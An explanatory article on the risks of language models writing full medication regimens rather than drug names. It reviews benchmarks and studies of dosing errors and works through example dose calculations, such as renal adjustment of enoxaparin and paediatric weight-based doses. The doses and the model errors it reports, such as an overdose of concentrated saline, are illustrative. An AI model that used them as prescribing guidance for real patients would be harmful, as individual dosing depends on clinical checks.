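# Risks when language models write full medication regimens instead of naming drugs

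## What a complete prescription contains and a drug list leaves out

A prescription states which medicine a pharmacy should supply and how a patient, or a nurse acting for the patient, should use it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce the same kind of text. When someone asks how to treat a chest infection, a model may give a drug-name-only recommendation, which names a drug ("amoxicillin") or a drug class ("a penicillin") and leaves every other detail to a clinician. It may instead write a full regimen, which gives the drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and duration for every medicine, usually with directions for the patient. Both kinds of answer can name the wrong drug, but only a full regimen can also state the wrong dose, such as a tenfold overdose.

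### The fields of an order

One line of a regimen is an order sentence, such as "amoxicillin 500 mg by mouth every 8 hours for 7 days". Before filling it, a pharmacist must still decide a few things, starting with which amoxicillin product to use. Here is the same order with every field filled in, for a pharmacy that stocks 250 mg capsules.

| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | amoxicillin | The active substance |
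| Strength | 250 mg per capsule | How much drug one capsule holds |
| Product form | capsule | Whether the patient swallows a capsule, drinks a liquid or has an injection |
| Dose | 500 | How much drug the patient takes at one time |
| Unit | mg | The scale of that number; in grams it would be a thousand times as much |
| Route | by mouth | How the drug enters the body |
| Frequency | every 8 hours | The gap between doses and, with the dose, the daily total (1,500 mg) |
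| Duration | 7 days | When treatment stops |
| Quantity | 42 capsules | How much the pharmacy hands over |
| Directions | "Take two capsules by mouth every 8 hours for 7 days" | What the patient actually does |

Strength and dose are easy to mix up because both are often in milligrams. In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about over-the-counter medicines, annotators calculated each dose by multiplying the number of tablets by their strength. Here the dose is 2 × 250 mg. If the pharmacy switches to 500 mg capsules, the dose stays the same, but the directions must change to one capsule and the quantity to 21. If the directions do not change, the patient takes 1,000 mg each time, even though each field looks normal on its own.

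So a regimen can be wrong because one part is wrong or because its parts contradict each other. HL7, which writes formats for exchanging health records, has a dosage format with separate fields for free text, timing, route, body site, method and patient instructions, and the entries in these fields can conflict. A Belgian government specification from eHealth therefore adds that the free text should carry the same information as the coded timing whenever both are present.

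The number of these fields an order needs depends on its purpose. For controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, such as opioids), the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Manner of issuance of prescriptions* (2011) requires the drug name, strength, dosage form, quantity and directions for use, and FindLaw shows the same wording as current in January 2025. Route and frequency belong in the directions and are not listed separately. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for building safety checks on medication advice, requires dosage entries to give amount, unit, route and frequency, and bars phrases like "standard dose". Weight-based doses must show the basis, as in "0.4 mg/kg IV bolus". Duration goes in its own field, as a definite span or as "chronic (ongoing)".

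Model output can also fall between a drug list and a full regimen. *MedicalOS* (2025), which describes a language-model system for hospital tasks, includes a sample recommendation for pneumonia of clarithromycin 250 mg every 12 hours for 7–14 days, followed by cautions, side effects and a link to the drug label. The sample omits the route, product form and quantity, and gives the duration as a range. At one 250 mg tablet per dose, the patient would need 14 tablets for 7 days or 28 for 14 days, so someone has to choose the duration before the pharmacy can dispense the drug.

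### From prescriber to patient

That someone is normally one of several people in a chain. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the chain at Amazon Pharmacy in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. A prescriber sends the order, and a data-entry technician retypes the directions in a standard format. A pharmacist then checks the entry and looks for interactions with the patient's other medicines. If something is wrong, the pharmacist sends the order back to be fixed. Otherwise it goes on to fulfilment and then to the patient, who has to follow the label.

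Pais and colleagues divide a prescription's directions, which pharmacists call the sig, into verb, dose, route, frequency and additional information, as in "take / one tablet / by mouth / once daily / for pain". Their example of a poor direction is "500 mg before procedure", which omits the route and leaves the patient to work out how many tablets make 500 mg. "Take one tablet by mouth before procedure" is clearer, but it is correct only if each tablet contains 500 mg, so the person rewriting the direction must know the product as well as the prescriber's words. Retyping also creates errors, and the worst example they give is a weekly methotrexate dose that becomes a daily one.

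If a model supplies only drug names, the prescriber still has to choose the dose, route, frequency and duration, and the rest of the process works as before. Prescribers get doses wrong too, and Pais and colleagues report that more than three quarters of medication errors occur during prescribing and administration. If the model writes a full regimen, the prescriber has to check values already on the screen instead of choosing them.

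When a patient consults a chatbot directly, no clinician or pharmacist is there to add a dose to a drug name or to check a full regimen, but only the regimen gives the patient enough information to act straight away.

A *medication error* is a preventable mistake at any stage of prescribing, dispensing or giving a medicine. A *near miss* is an error that someone catches and corrects before it reaches the patient. An *adverse drug event* is harm from a medicine, whether or not anyone made an error, so a first allergic rash from correctly prescribed penicillin counts. Most errors do no harm; Pais and colleagues put the share that do at about 1%. They also cite at least 1.5 million preventable adverse drug events a year in the United States, a total from older reports, and add that recent studies suggest it may be considerably higher. In tests of language models, a count of wrong doses on paper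 measures errors and doesn't show how many patients would be injured.

### Recommendation as a list of drug classes

Researchers were building medication recommenders well before chatbots, and for years these systems could not recommend a wrong dose because they did not output doses. *GAMENet* (Shang, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) defined the task in a form that many later papers kept. The input is standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures, plus records of earlier visits. The output is a row of 145 zeros and ones, one for each class of medicine, where a one means "give something from this class".

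The classes come from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, a World Health Organization scheme that sorts medicines at five levels of detail. GAMENet uses the third level. For one patient with a brain tumour, high blood lipids and gout, the doctors' prescriptions came to 15 codes, including N02B, which covers painkillers and fever reducers. GAMENet matched 11 of the 15. Even with the right code, someone would still have to choose a drug from the class, such as paracetamol or aspirin, and then fill in the other nine fields.

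*SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) kept the same kind of output, with 131 classes, and added information about the drugs' molecular structure. Its Jaccard similarity, the number of classes shared by the predicted and real prescriptions divided by the number in either, was 0.52. Known interactions affected 5.9% of the drug pairs in its predictions, compared with 8.1% in the doctors' own prescriptions. "Safe" in the system's name refers to this measure, which doesn't account for how much of each drug the patient would get.

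Both systems learned from data that included doses. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. According to the MIMIC documentation, its prescriptions table has more than four million rows, with columns for product strength, dose, dose unit, route, and start and end dates. The newer MIMIC-IV also has a column for doses per 24 hours. Researchers dropped these details when they converted the prescriptions to third-level ATC codes, the format of the interaction data they used to penalise dangerous combinations. That was a reasonable choice for studying which drug classes clash, but a prescriber also has to decide how much of each drug to give, by what route and for how long.

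A drug list also leaves out timing. Models make a single prediction for each hospital stay, although doctors change orders throughout it. Shang and colleagues predicted only medicines from the first 24 hours, reasoning that this is often the most critical period, but even that output doesn't show the order in which to give the medicines. In a later critique, *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that sets of medicines from different moments of one stay had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.054.

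Chen and colleagues also point to heparin and enoxaparin, two blood thinners that share the third-level code B01A. Hospital staff often infuse heparin continuously into a vein and adjust the rate based on repeated clotting tests. Enoxaparin is usually injected under the skin once or twice a day, mostly without such tests. Because the kidneys clear it, patients with poor kidney function need a lower dose or a different drug. WHOCC's *ATC DDD index*, the official list, also puts warfarin, low-dose aspirin for preventing clots and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase in B01A. A system that predicts B01A for a patient on heparin receives full credit, but a reader who took the prediction to mean alteplase would give a very different treatment.

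Methotrexate, the other standard example, treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and is used as chemotherapy at high intravenous doses. The drug's name is the same in both cases, but the official codes partly separate them. WHOCC puts all oral methotrexate, and pre-filled syringes for uses other than cancer, under L04AX03. It puts injections for cancer in a separate group that differs even at the third level of the code. For methotrexate, a list of plain drug names therefore loses more information than a list of correctly assigned codes would, but neither includes the dose.

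The ATC index lists a "defined daily dose" for many individual drugs, but this is a unit for measuring drug consumption across populations, not a dose to prescribe. These values are assigned two levels below the codes that GAMENet predicts. For aspirin used against clots, the value is "1 tablet", whatever the tablet's strength.

When language models arrived, researchers first fitted them into the same task. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model*, worried that a model writing freely would name drugs that were not in the hospital's list. They removed the part of the model that produces words and put in a layer that gives one probability per medicine:

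ŷ = σ(W · h)

Here h is the model's internal representation of the patient's record, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ converts each medicine's score to a number between 0 and 1. Every medicine whose number is above a chosen threshold goes on the list. The altered model can read a record in ordinary language, but it cannot write text, so it cannot give a dose such as "500 mg".

A drug list can still be harmful even when it leaves out the doses. In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models that had kept their ability to write and found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 recommended about 86 medicines per patient where doctors had prescribed about 23. That model is long out of date, and the figure is not evidence about the models of late 2026.

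Researchers still use the class-based task. PyHealth, a software library for health-care research, includes a version of GAMENet that accepts only third-level ATC codes. In *PACE-RAG* (2026), a language model reads the records of similar patients and is instructed to identify which medication classes doctors newly added. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) tries to refine predicted sets of medicines. A good score on this kind of work is evidence about drug selection but not about dosing, because the answers contain no doses.

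### How a model writes a number

An ordinary language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produces a dose such as "500 mg" by the same process as an instruction such as "take with food".

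Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and a medicine is dosed at 15 mg per kilogram, so the right dose is 270 mg. A model might multiply and write "270 mg", or it might write "250 mg" because that number often follows the drug's name in its training text. Both answers are fluent, and nothing in how the model generates text forces it to multiply before writing the dose.

Current models can do far harder mathematics than 18 × 15. A network can calculate internally, write out the steps so that later tokens depend on them, or pass the numbers to a calculator program. But "250 mg" looks the same in an order however the model arrived at it. If the model also prints the weight, the rule and the multiplication, a pharmacist can check them against the patient's record and the drug label, rather than having to find the weight and the rule and redo the calculation.

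## How often models get whole regimens right

A regimen is right only if every field of every order is right, so small error rates add up quickly. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model names the right drug 95% of the time and fills in each of five further fields (dose, unit, route, frequency and duration) correctly 98% of the time. Suppose also that each error is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that one full order is right is then:

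0.95 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.86

For a patient on eight medicines, the chance that all eight names are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The chance that all eight full orders are right is 0.86⁸, or about 30%. The model in this example is more reliable on each added field than on each drug name, but the regimen has 40 added fields and only eight names. The regimen would contain 1.2 errors on average, with 0.4 in the names and 0.8 in the added fields, which a drug list omits.

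### Errors that come in groups

Real errors are not independent. A model that misses a line about failing kidneys may set the doses of three drugs too high. A model that copies an order from the patient's current medicines copies all six fields, right or wrong. If a model picks the wrong drug but writes a normal dose of it, it is hard to decide whether the dose counts as a second error. A wrong unit in the dose can also carry over into the directions, which the model writes afterwards.

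The share of fully correct regimens depends heavily on how errors are distributed among patients. With the same invented rates, as many as 95% of regimens could be perfect if all the errors fell on the other 5%, which would be full of mistakes. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, no regimen would be perfect, because there are 1.2 errors per regimen on average. Even exact error rates for every field would therefore not give the share of correct regimens, which can only be measured by checking whole sets of orders.

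Chen and colleagues did something close to this in RxEval, from May 2026. They built 1,547 questions from the MIMIC-IV records of 584 patients. Each question gives a patient's history, a timeline of lab results, procedures, scans and earlier orders up to one moment in the hospital stay, and a list of options such as "levofloxacin, 750 mg, by mouth". The model has to pick every order the doctors wrote at that moment, without knowing how many there are. A question normally has five wrong options and, on average, two correct ones, though a few have many more correct ones.

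The main score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of the chosen options that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct options that the model chose:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Exact match is stricter because it counts only perfect sets. If a model picks both correct options and one wrong one, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8, but its exact match is zero.

Among 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1, at 77.1 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B had the worst, at 45.2. Random picking scored 31.3. Chen and colleagues give Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.1% as the best exact-match rate, but their results table shows 48.7% for GPT-5 and 47.9% for GPT-5.4. No model found the exact set in half of the questions, even though the correct orders were among the options. All 16 models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

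The two leading models differed in their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 84.6% of the correct options, against 69.0% for GPT-5, but a larger share of its choices were wrong. A prescriber would more often have to catch missing drugs in GPT-5's answers and extra drugs in Gemini's.

Larger sets were much harder. GPT-5's exact match fell from 69.2% on questions with one correct option to 6.0% on those with seven or more, close to the 7.6% that the die-rolling model would give by multiplying seven independent chances of 69.2%. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 36.7% to 20.0%, where the same calculation would give about 0.1%. Gemini tended to choose too many options, and questions had about five wrong options regardless of how many were correct, so much of its risk of error didn't grow with the size of the set. Since the calculation was so far off for Gemini, its close fit to GPT-5's result may be partly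 luck.

The answer key is also imperfect, because it counts whatever the hospital's doctors ordered as correct, and doctors make mistakes. The options labeled wrong seem more reliable, since a physician who reviewed 95 of them judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

### Risks that both kinds of answer share

This table shows which errors a model can make with a drug name alone.

| Error | Example | Possible in a drug list? |
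|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Amoxicillin for a patient allergic to penicillin | Yes |
| Contraindication | A drug that the patient's other illness makes unsafe | Yes |
| Interaction | Ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, which raises the risk of bleeding | Yes |
| Needless drug | A muscle relaxant for a patient without muscle spasms | Yes |
| Missing drug | No antibiotic for a patient with sepsis | Yes |
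| Wrong dose or unit | 5 g where the patient needs 500 mg | No |
| Wrong route | A medicine for swallowing, ordered into a vein | No |
| Wrong frequency | Methotrexate every day instead of every week | No |
| Wrong duration | Three days of a seven-day antibiotic course | No |
| Contradictory fields | A 500 mg dose with directions to take two 500 mg capsules | No |

The two groups are not perfectly distinct. Suggesting enoxaparin for a patient with weak kidneys may be acceptable if the clinician then lowers the dose, but the same choice of drug becomes an error if the model itself writes the usual dose. Detail can also help a reader catch a mistake, as when the dose and route of methotrexate show which disease the model meant to treat.

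In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two of the shared risks, contraindications and drug interactions, without any doses. They had a language model write consultations between a doctor and a patient and kept 2,443, of which 1,063 contained a contraindication and 1,380 an interaction. The model under test then chose among three named drugs: one unrelated to the symptoms, one that treated them but was unsafe for this patient, and one that treated them safely.

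DeepSeek-R1 did best of the eight models, scoring 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, but the models averaged 28.2% on interactions. An average below chance over so many questions means that the models favoured a wrong option, most likely the drug that fitted the symptoms but interacted with another medicine.

Some of those wrong answers may be defensible. Zhao and colleagues chose as the "safe" drug one that treats the same condition and whose database entry does not mention the risk in question, but a doctor might have other reasons to avoid it. GPT-4 also rated the consultations for realism, which clinicians could have done better. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so these scores don't show how well current models perform.

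Newer models made similar mistakes in RxEval. Chen and colleagues separate oversight errors, where a model ignores a fact in the record, from reasoning errors, where it fails to draw a conclusion from the facts. GPT-5.4 made an oversight error when it chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made one when it chose a concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high.

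The reasoning errors were less obvious. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient with a creatinine level of 2.3 mg/dL. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, so this level suggested a kidney problem that the record did not state explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose labetalol, a blood pressure drug, for a patient whose blood pressure was high because of alcohol withdrawal.

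Oversight errors may be fairly easy to reduce. Chen and colleagues found 137 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list. When they repeated the list at the end of the prompt and reran the questions, the model no longer chose such a drug in 117 cases (85.4%). So the models could usually rule these drugs out when the allergy was close to the question, but often failed when it was thousands of words earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, may respond differently.

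Repeating part of the record is less likely to fix a reasoning error, because the record contains the creatinine value but not the conclusion that the patient's kidneys work poorly. Missing that conclusion is more harmful when the model writes a full regimen than when it only names drugs. Poor kidney function rules out some drugs and requires smaller or less frequent doses of others, so a model that overlooks it can choose an acceptable drug and still order it at a dangerous dose or frequency.

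Longer records lowered scores for some models but not others. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell from 75.1 on questions from early in a hospital stay to 68.3 on questions from late in the stay, when the timeline is longest, while GPT-5 stayed at about 71 to 72 throughout. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini without the whole patient profile, which includes allergies, past illnesses and home medicines, and its F1 fell from 71.3 to 62.9. Even then, the model could assemble a fairly plausible set of orders without knowing the patient's allergies.

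### What the dose questions test

Every option in RxEval includes a dose and a route, but a model could ignore both without losing marks, so a good score is not evidence of good dosing. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the wrong options, instructing it to use realistic doses and never to reuse a correct drug. They also skipped any moment at which the same drug name appeared twice in the doctors' orders. Unless the language model broke its instructions, no question offers the right drug at two different doses, such as 500 mg and 5 g.

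RxEval is still a test of choosing drugs, although it can separate heparin from enoxaparin, which the older class codes could not do. Its sample question has nine options, all for different drugs, and none gives a frequency or duration. The patient is allergic to penicillin, so one of the wrong options, amoxicillin-clavulanate 875 mg, would be wrong at any dose.

Chen and colleagues used multiple choice because a simple scoring program could mark acceptable free-text answers as errors, such as a drug that is just as good as the doctor's choice or a different name for the same drug. The drawback is that the model never has to produce a number of its own.

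A Chinese benchmark does have wrong options that differ in dose. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?*, presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. One question is about the single oral dose of azithromycin for an adult with chlamydia, and the options include 1.0 g and 1.5 g. The benchmark, ChiDrug, has 651 questions on dosage and administration, 705 on indications (what a drug is for) and 838 on which drug to recommend to a patient. These are the percentages that eight commercial models got right:

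| Model | Indication | Dosage | Drug recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoYi | 77.9 | 81.1 | 65.3 |
| GLM-4 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 72.1 | 69.0 | 61.2 |
| Doubao | 71.2 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Baichuan 4 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 53.0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 65.3 | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Average | 72.6 | 67.9 | 58.5 |

All eight models did better on dosage than on drug recommendation, but the two sets of questions differ too much to show that doses are easier to get right than drugs. ChiDrug's dosage questions come from drug leaflets, and the answer is a standard dose that a model can remember. The recommendation questions come from conversations with patients, and their wrong options are drugs that treat the same symptoms but are unsuitable for the patient, for example because she is pregnant. The comparison would be fairer if the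 dosage questions required the model to calculate a dose from a child's weight or an adult's kidney function.

Indication and dosage make a better comparison, because both sets of questions come from the same leaflets. Five of the eight models did worse on dosage than on indication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20 points. A model can evidently identify what a drug is for without getting the dose right. XiaoYi, the clear leader on dosage, did better on dosage than on indication, but it is made by the iFlytek group, whose staff built the benchmark. Another iFlytek model, Spark, generated the questions. Three outside models and licensed doctors then checked them, which removes some bad questions but may not remove any advantage for iFlytek's own models.

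Wu and colleagues also tried to make a model hold back when it did not know the answer. They used HuatuoGPT2, an open medical model that got 55.8% of the dosage questions right. Adding "I don't know" to the options did not help, since the model was right on only 54.3% of the questions it still answered. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of doubt, raised this to 64.8%, which still left more than a third of the remaining answers wrong. HuatuoGPT2 was already weak when they tested it, and stronger models may judge their own knowledge better.

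### Complete regimens for intensive-care patients

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), critical-care specialists had four models write whole regimens in autumn 2023 and asked pharmacists to grade them. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all long out of date, so the numbers are of historical interest.

Each model first saw an example patient with an approved medicine list. It then received seven new cases, one at a time. Each case gave the patient's history, lab values, vital signs, home medicines and current medicines, and the model wrote an updated list. Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model had written it. They decided whether to continue or stop each medicine, gave their reasons, and noted whether the regimen contained any life-threatening recommendations.

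GPT-4 wrote 106 orders for the seven patients, or about 15 each. At the hypothetical error rates from the start of this section, a model would get all 15 drug names right 46% of the time, but all 15 full orders right only 10% of the time.

Seven pharmacists each reviewed every model's regimens for seven cases, giving 49 reviews per model. They flagged life-threatening advice in eight reviews for GPT-4 (16.3%), 14 for Llama 2 (28.6%), 19 for GPT-3.5 (38.8%) and 28 for Claude 2 (57.1%). These are shares of reviews, not regimens, which matters because the pharmacists often disagreed. Each GPT-3.5 regimen was flagged by at least one pharmacist, but on average by fewer than three of the seven. The eight flags for GPT-4 were spread across three of its seven regimens.

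The median pharmacist found 29 ordinary errors in GPT-4's seven regimens, or about four per patient. Most were what Chase and colleagues call therapy optimization, such as replacing a twice-daily blood pressure drug with a simpler once-daily one. The median pharmacist listed 19 of these, along with seven drugs the patient had no reason to take and one overt error. The needless drugs are a risk whether a model writes full regimens or only names drugs, since a plain list would have included them too.

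In the study's worst example, a model ordered 250 mL of 23.4% saline, a very concentrated salt solution, for a patient with dangerously high pressure inside the skull. The usual amount in such an emergency is 30 mL, so the order contained about 58 g of salt instead of about 7 g. The drug was a reasonable choice and the concentration was right, but the volume was wrong. If the model had written only "hypertonic saline", a doctor would have had to choose the volume and would probably have chosen the usual one.

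GPT-3.5 ordered the antibiotic vancomycin differently for two patients. It ordered a single 1,250 mg dose for one, with no target blood level, and 1,250 mg every 12 hours for the other, with a target. Models also copied current orders unchanged. One kept norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, at exactly 0.09 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although staff would normally adjust the rate to reach a target pressure. Several regimens did not adjust doses for poor kidney function, and some called for oral medicines to be given into a vein.

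GPT-3.5 made another mistake that a check of the dose alone would miss. It recognised sepsis and ordered the amount of fluid in the guidelines, 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, for a patient who had already received it.

Chase and colleagues did not count wrong doses separately from wrong drugs, so their results cannot show how much of the danger came from the fields beyond the drug name. They also ran each model only once on each case, and the vancomycin orders suggest that a second run might have produced a different regimen.

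### Harm in medical advice as a whole

The most recent large test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), covers every kind of medical advice, not only medicines. It uses 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each case has ten variants that change details without changing the right advice. Wu and colleagues updated the results with newer models in mid-2026.

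Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, such as starting nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action that scores 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one that scores 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave it the most extreme harm rating.

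Across 20 general models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Giving no advice would have had the same potential in 37% of cases, so every system did better than that. The four medical tools had the lowest rates. They use retrieval, in which software finds passages from medical articles or guidelines for the model to use in its answer. All the models did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same.

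More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grading may have been too harsh on some of these. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a short answer. But a missing drug is also an omission, and checking the doses of the listed drugs won't reveal it.

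In one sample case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with three other drugs beforehand and a slower infusion over 90 to 120 minutes. Those details could all be correct for a patient who can safely have nivolumab, but the plan would be dangerous for this patient, whose treatment should have stopped.

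The scores give little information about doses. A model gets half credit if it recommends the right medicine with a different dose or duration. A course that is one day short could earn the same mark as a tenfold overdose, unless the overdose matches a separate action that the doctors had rated as harmful. A drug name with no dose would probably also get half credit. Equal credit may be fair in a test of general advice, but a wrong dose in a medication order is more dangerous than a missing one.

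Companies have already tested newer models on the benchmark or reported results from such tests. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's medical tool did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no figures for any of the three.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models with doctors. In April 2026, 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references and web search but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. The same program graded their plans against the same lists of actions.

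The doctors scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Those who used AI outscored those who did not by a wider margin, though skilled doctors may have been more willing to use it. In cases where they consulted a chatbot, they sent it fewer than two messages on average, and sending more was not associated with a better score.

Many doctors left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the model's recommendations to each doctor's own plan would have produced higher scores than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone, because the doctors and the model had missed different things.

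## Wrong amounts for the individual patient

Several smaller studies tested dosing directly, each for one group of drugs or patients. Their results ranged from a perfect score to unsafe doses in nine cases out of ten. The studies used different models and set different tasks. Some questions supplied every number and needed only a short calculation, while others described a patient and required the model to identify the relevant facts.

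Drug references usually list a dose for a typical adult. Adjusting that dose for a particular patient can take several steps, and a model can make a mistake at each one.

| Adjustment | Why it changes the dose | How a model can get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Many hospital patients get 40 mg of enoxaparin once a day to prevent clots, but treating a clot takes 1 mg/kg every 12 hours | Orders the prevention dose for a patient who already has a clot |
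| Weight | Some doses go by actual weight, others by the ideal weight for the patient's height | Multiplies by the wrong weight |
| Kidney function | Drugs that leave the body through the kidneys build up when the kidneys slow down | Orders the usual dose although the lab results show weak kidneys |
| Liver function | The liver breaks down many drugs, including the anaesthetic lidocaine | Misses liver disease that shows only in several lab results taken together |
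| Age | Newborns and very old people clear many drugs slowly | Scales an adult dose down by weight alone for a newborn |
| Interacting drugs | Fluconazole, an antifungal, raises the blood level of the transplant drug tacrolimus | Adds fluconazole and leaves the tacrolimus dose as it was |
| Maximum dose | A child's paracetamol dose of 15 mg/kg stops rising at 1 g | Orders 1,200 mg for a teenager who weighs 80 kg |
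| Starting or maintenance dose | Adults often start the epilepsy drug lamotrigine at 25 mg a day and build up over weeks, in many cases to 200 mg | Orders 200 mg from the first day, which raises the risk of a severe rash |

Most orders need only a few of these adjustments, and the finished order shows only the final number. The teenager's 1,200 mg is arithmetically correct (80 × 15), so someone who repeats the multiplication without knowing about the 1 g limit will get the same answer.

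### A worked case

Suppose a woman of 82 has a clot in a leg vein. She weighs 52 kg and her creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL, which is only moderately above the normal range. But creatinine comes from muscle, and a small woman of 82 has little muscle, so her kidneys may be much weaker than the number suggests. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault published in 1976, takes this into account. It estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

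clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For a woman, the result is multiplied by 0.85. In this case:

(140 − 82) × 52 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 2,563.6 ÷ 100.8 ≈ 25 mL/min

A man of 40 who weighs 80 kg and has exactly the same creatinine would have a clearance of about 79.

According to the US label for enoxaparin, the usual treatment dose is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, but patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min should have 1 mg/kg only once a day. So this woman needs 52 mg a day. The usual regimen would have the correct drug, route and injection size, but it would give her 104 mg a day, twice the right amount of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

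Her lab report might seem to support the higher dose. Laboratories often print an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), another measure of kidney function, and the standard 2021 equation puts hers at about 38. If a model compares that figure with the label's limit of 30, it will choose two injections a day. But the eGFR equation leaves out her weight and gives a result for a body of standard size, and she is smaller.

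Both estimates also assume that her creatinine level is steady. If her kidneys had begun to fail the day before, the level would still be rising, and her true clearance could be well below 25.

### Different causes of the same error

A model could write the twice-daily order because it lacks the rule about a clearance below 30. It could also have the rule but overlook the creatinine result. Or it could use both and miscalculate. Leaving the 1.4 out of the formula, for example, gives a clearance of 36. (Leaving out the 0.85 gives 29.9, so that mistake would happen to do no harm here.)

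Each cause needs a different remedy. A calculator would prevent only the miscalculation, and a passage from the drug label would supply only the missing rule. Neither would help if the model never uses the creatinine result. Researchers have to control what they give the model to find out which cause is most common, and the studies below varied widely in how much they did this.

### Arithmetic with every number supplied

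Models did best when they only had to calculate. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards on nine questions between June and August 2024. In one question, a doctor has ordered 10 mg/kg of the painkiller dipyrone for a child who weighs 10 kg, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg, which is 0.4 mL.

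GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered all nine questions correctly. The nurses, who do this kind of calculation as part of their job and had about 11 years of experience on average, got 93.1% right. 17% of them missed the question they found hardest. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got only six of the nine right.

Nine questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that gets one question in ten wrong would still have a 39% chance of answering all nine correctly (0.9⁹). Levin and colleagues also call the Anthropic model Claude 3.0 in some places and Claude 3.5 in others, so it is unclear which version got the perfect score.

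They report that the models took 16 to 75 seconds, while the nurses took an average of 27 minutes. But the standard deviation of the nurses' times was more than two hours. Some of them probably left the online survey open while they did something else, so the average is a poor measure of how fast nurses calculate.

Plain multiplication is probably no longer a major source of dosing errors in the leading models. But the nine questions left out most of the adjustments in the table above. The child's dose was already set at 10 mg/kg, so neither the nurses nor the models had to judge whether it was right for the illness or the child's kidney function.

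### Facts about drugs

Questions about drug facts leave out the patient. *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?* (Kudaş, 2026) reports a November 2025 test with 150 such questions on five drugs that stop the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. These drugs have a narrow range of safe and effective doses. Too little tacrolimus can lead to rejection, and too much can damage the new kidney, so doctors measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose to reach a target.

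Two transplant pharmacists and a transplant physician graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.1 gave accurate and usable answers to 91.3% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 87.3%, Claude to 86.7% and Gemini to 85.3%. Between 1.3% and 4.7% of each model's answers contained a factual error, and the other answers that fell short were correct but vague. The differences between the models were small enough to be due to chance.

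All four models scored lower on dosing questions (81% to 89%) than on questions about how the drugs work (92% to 97%). Most of the shortfall came from vague answers, such as advice to "monitor levels" when the question called for more detail. Such advice leaves the amount to a clinician, as a list of drugs does, which is unhelpful to a doctor who needs a number but safer than giving a wrong one.

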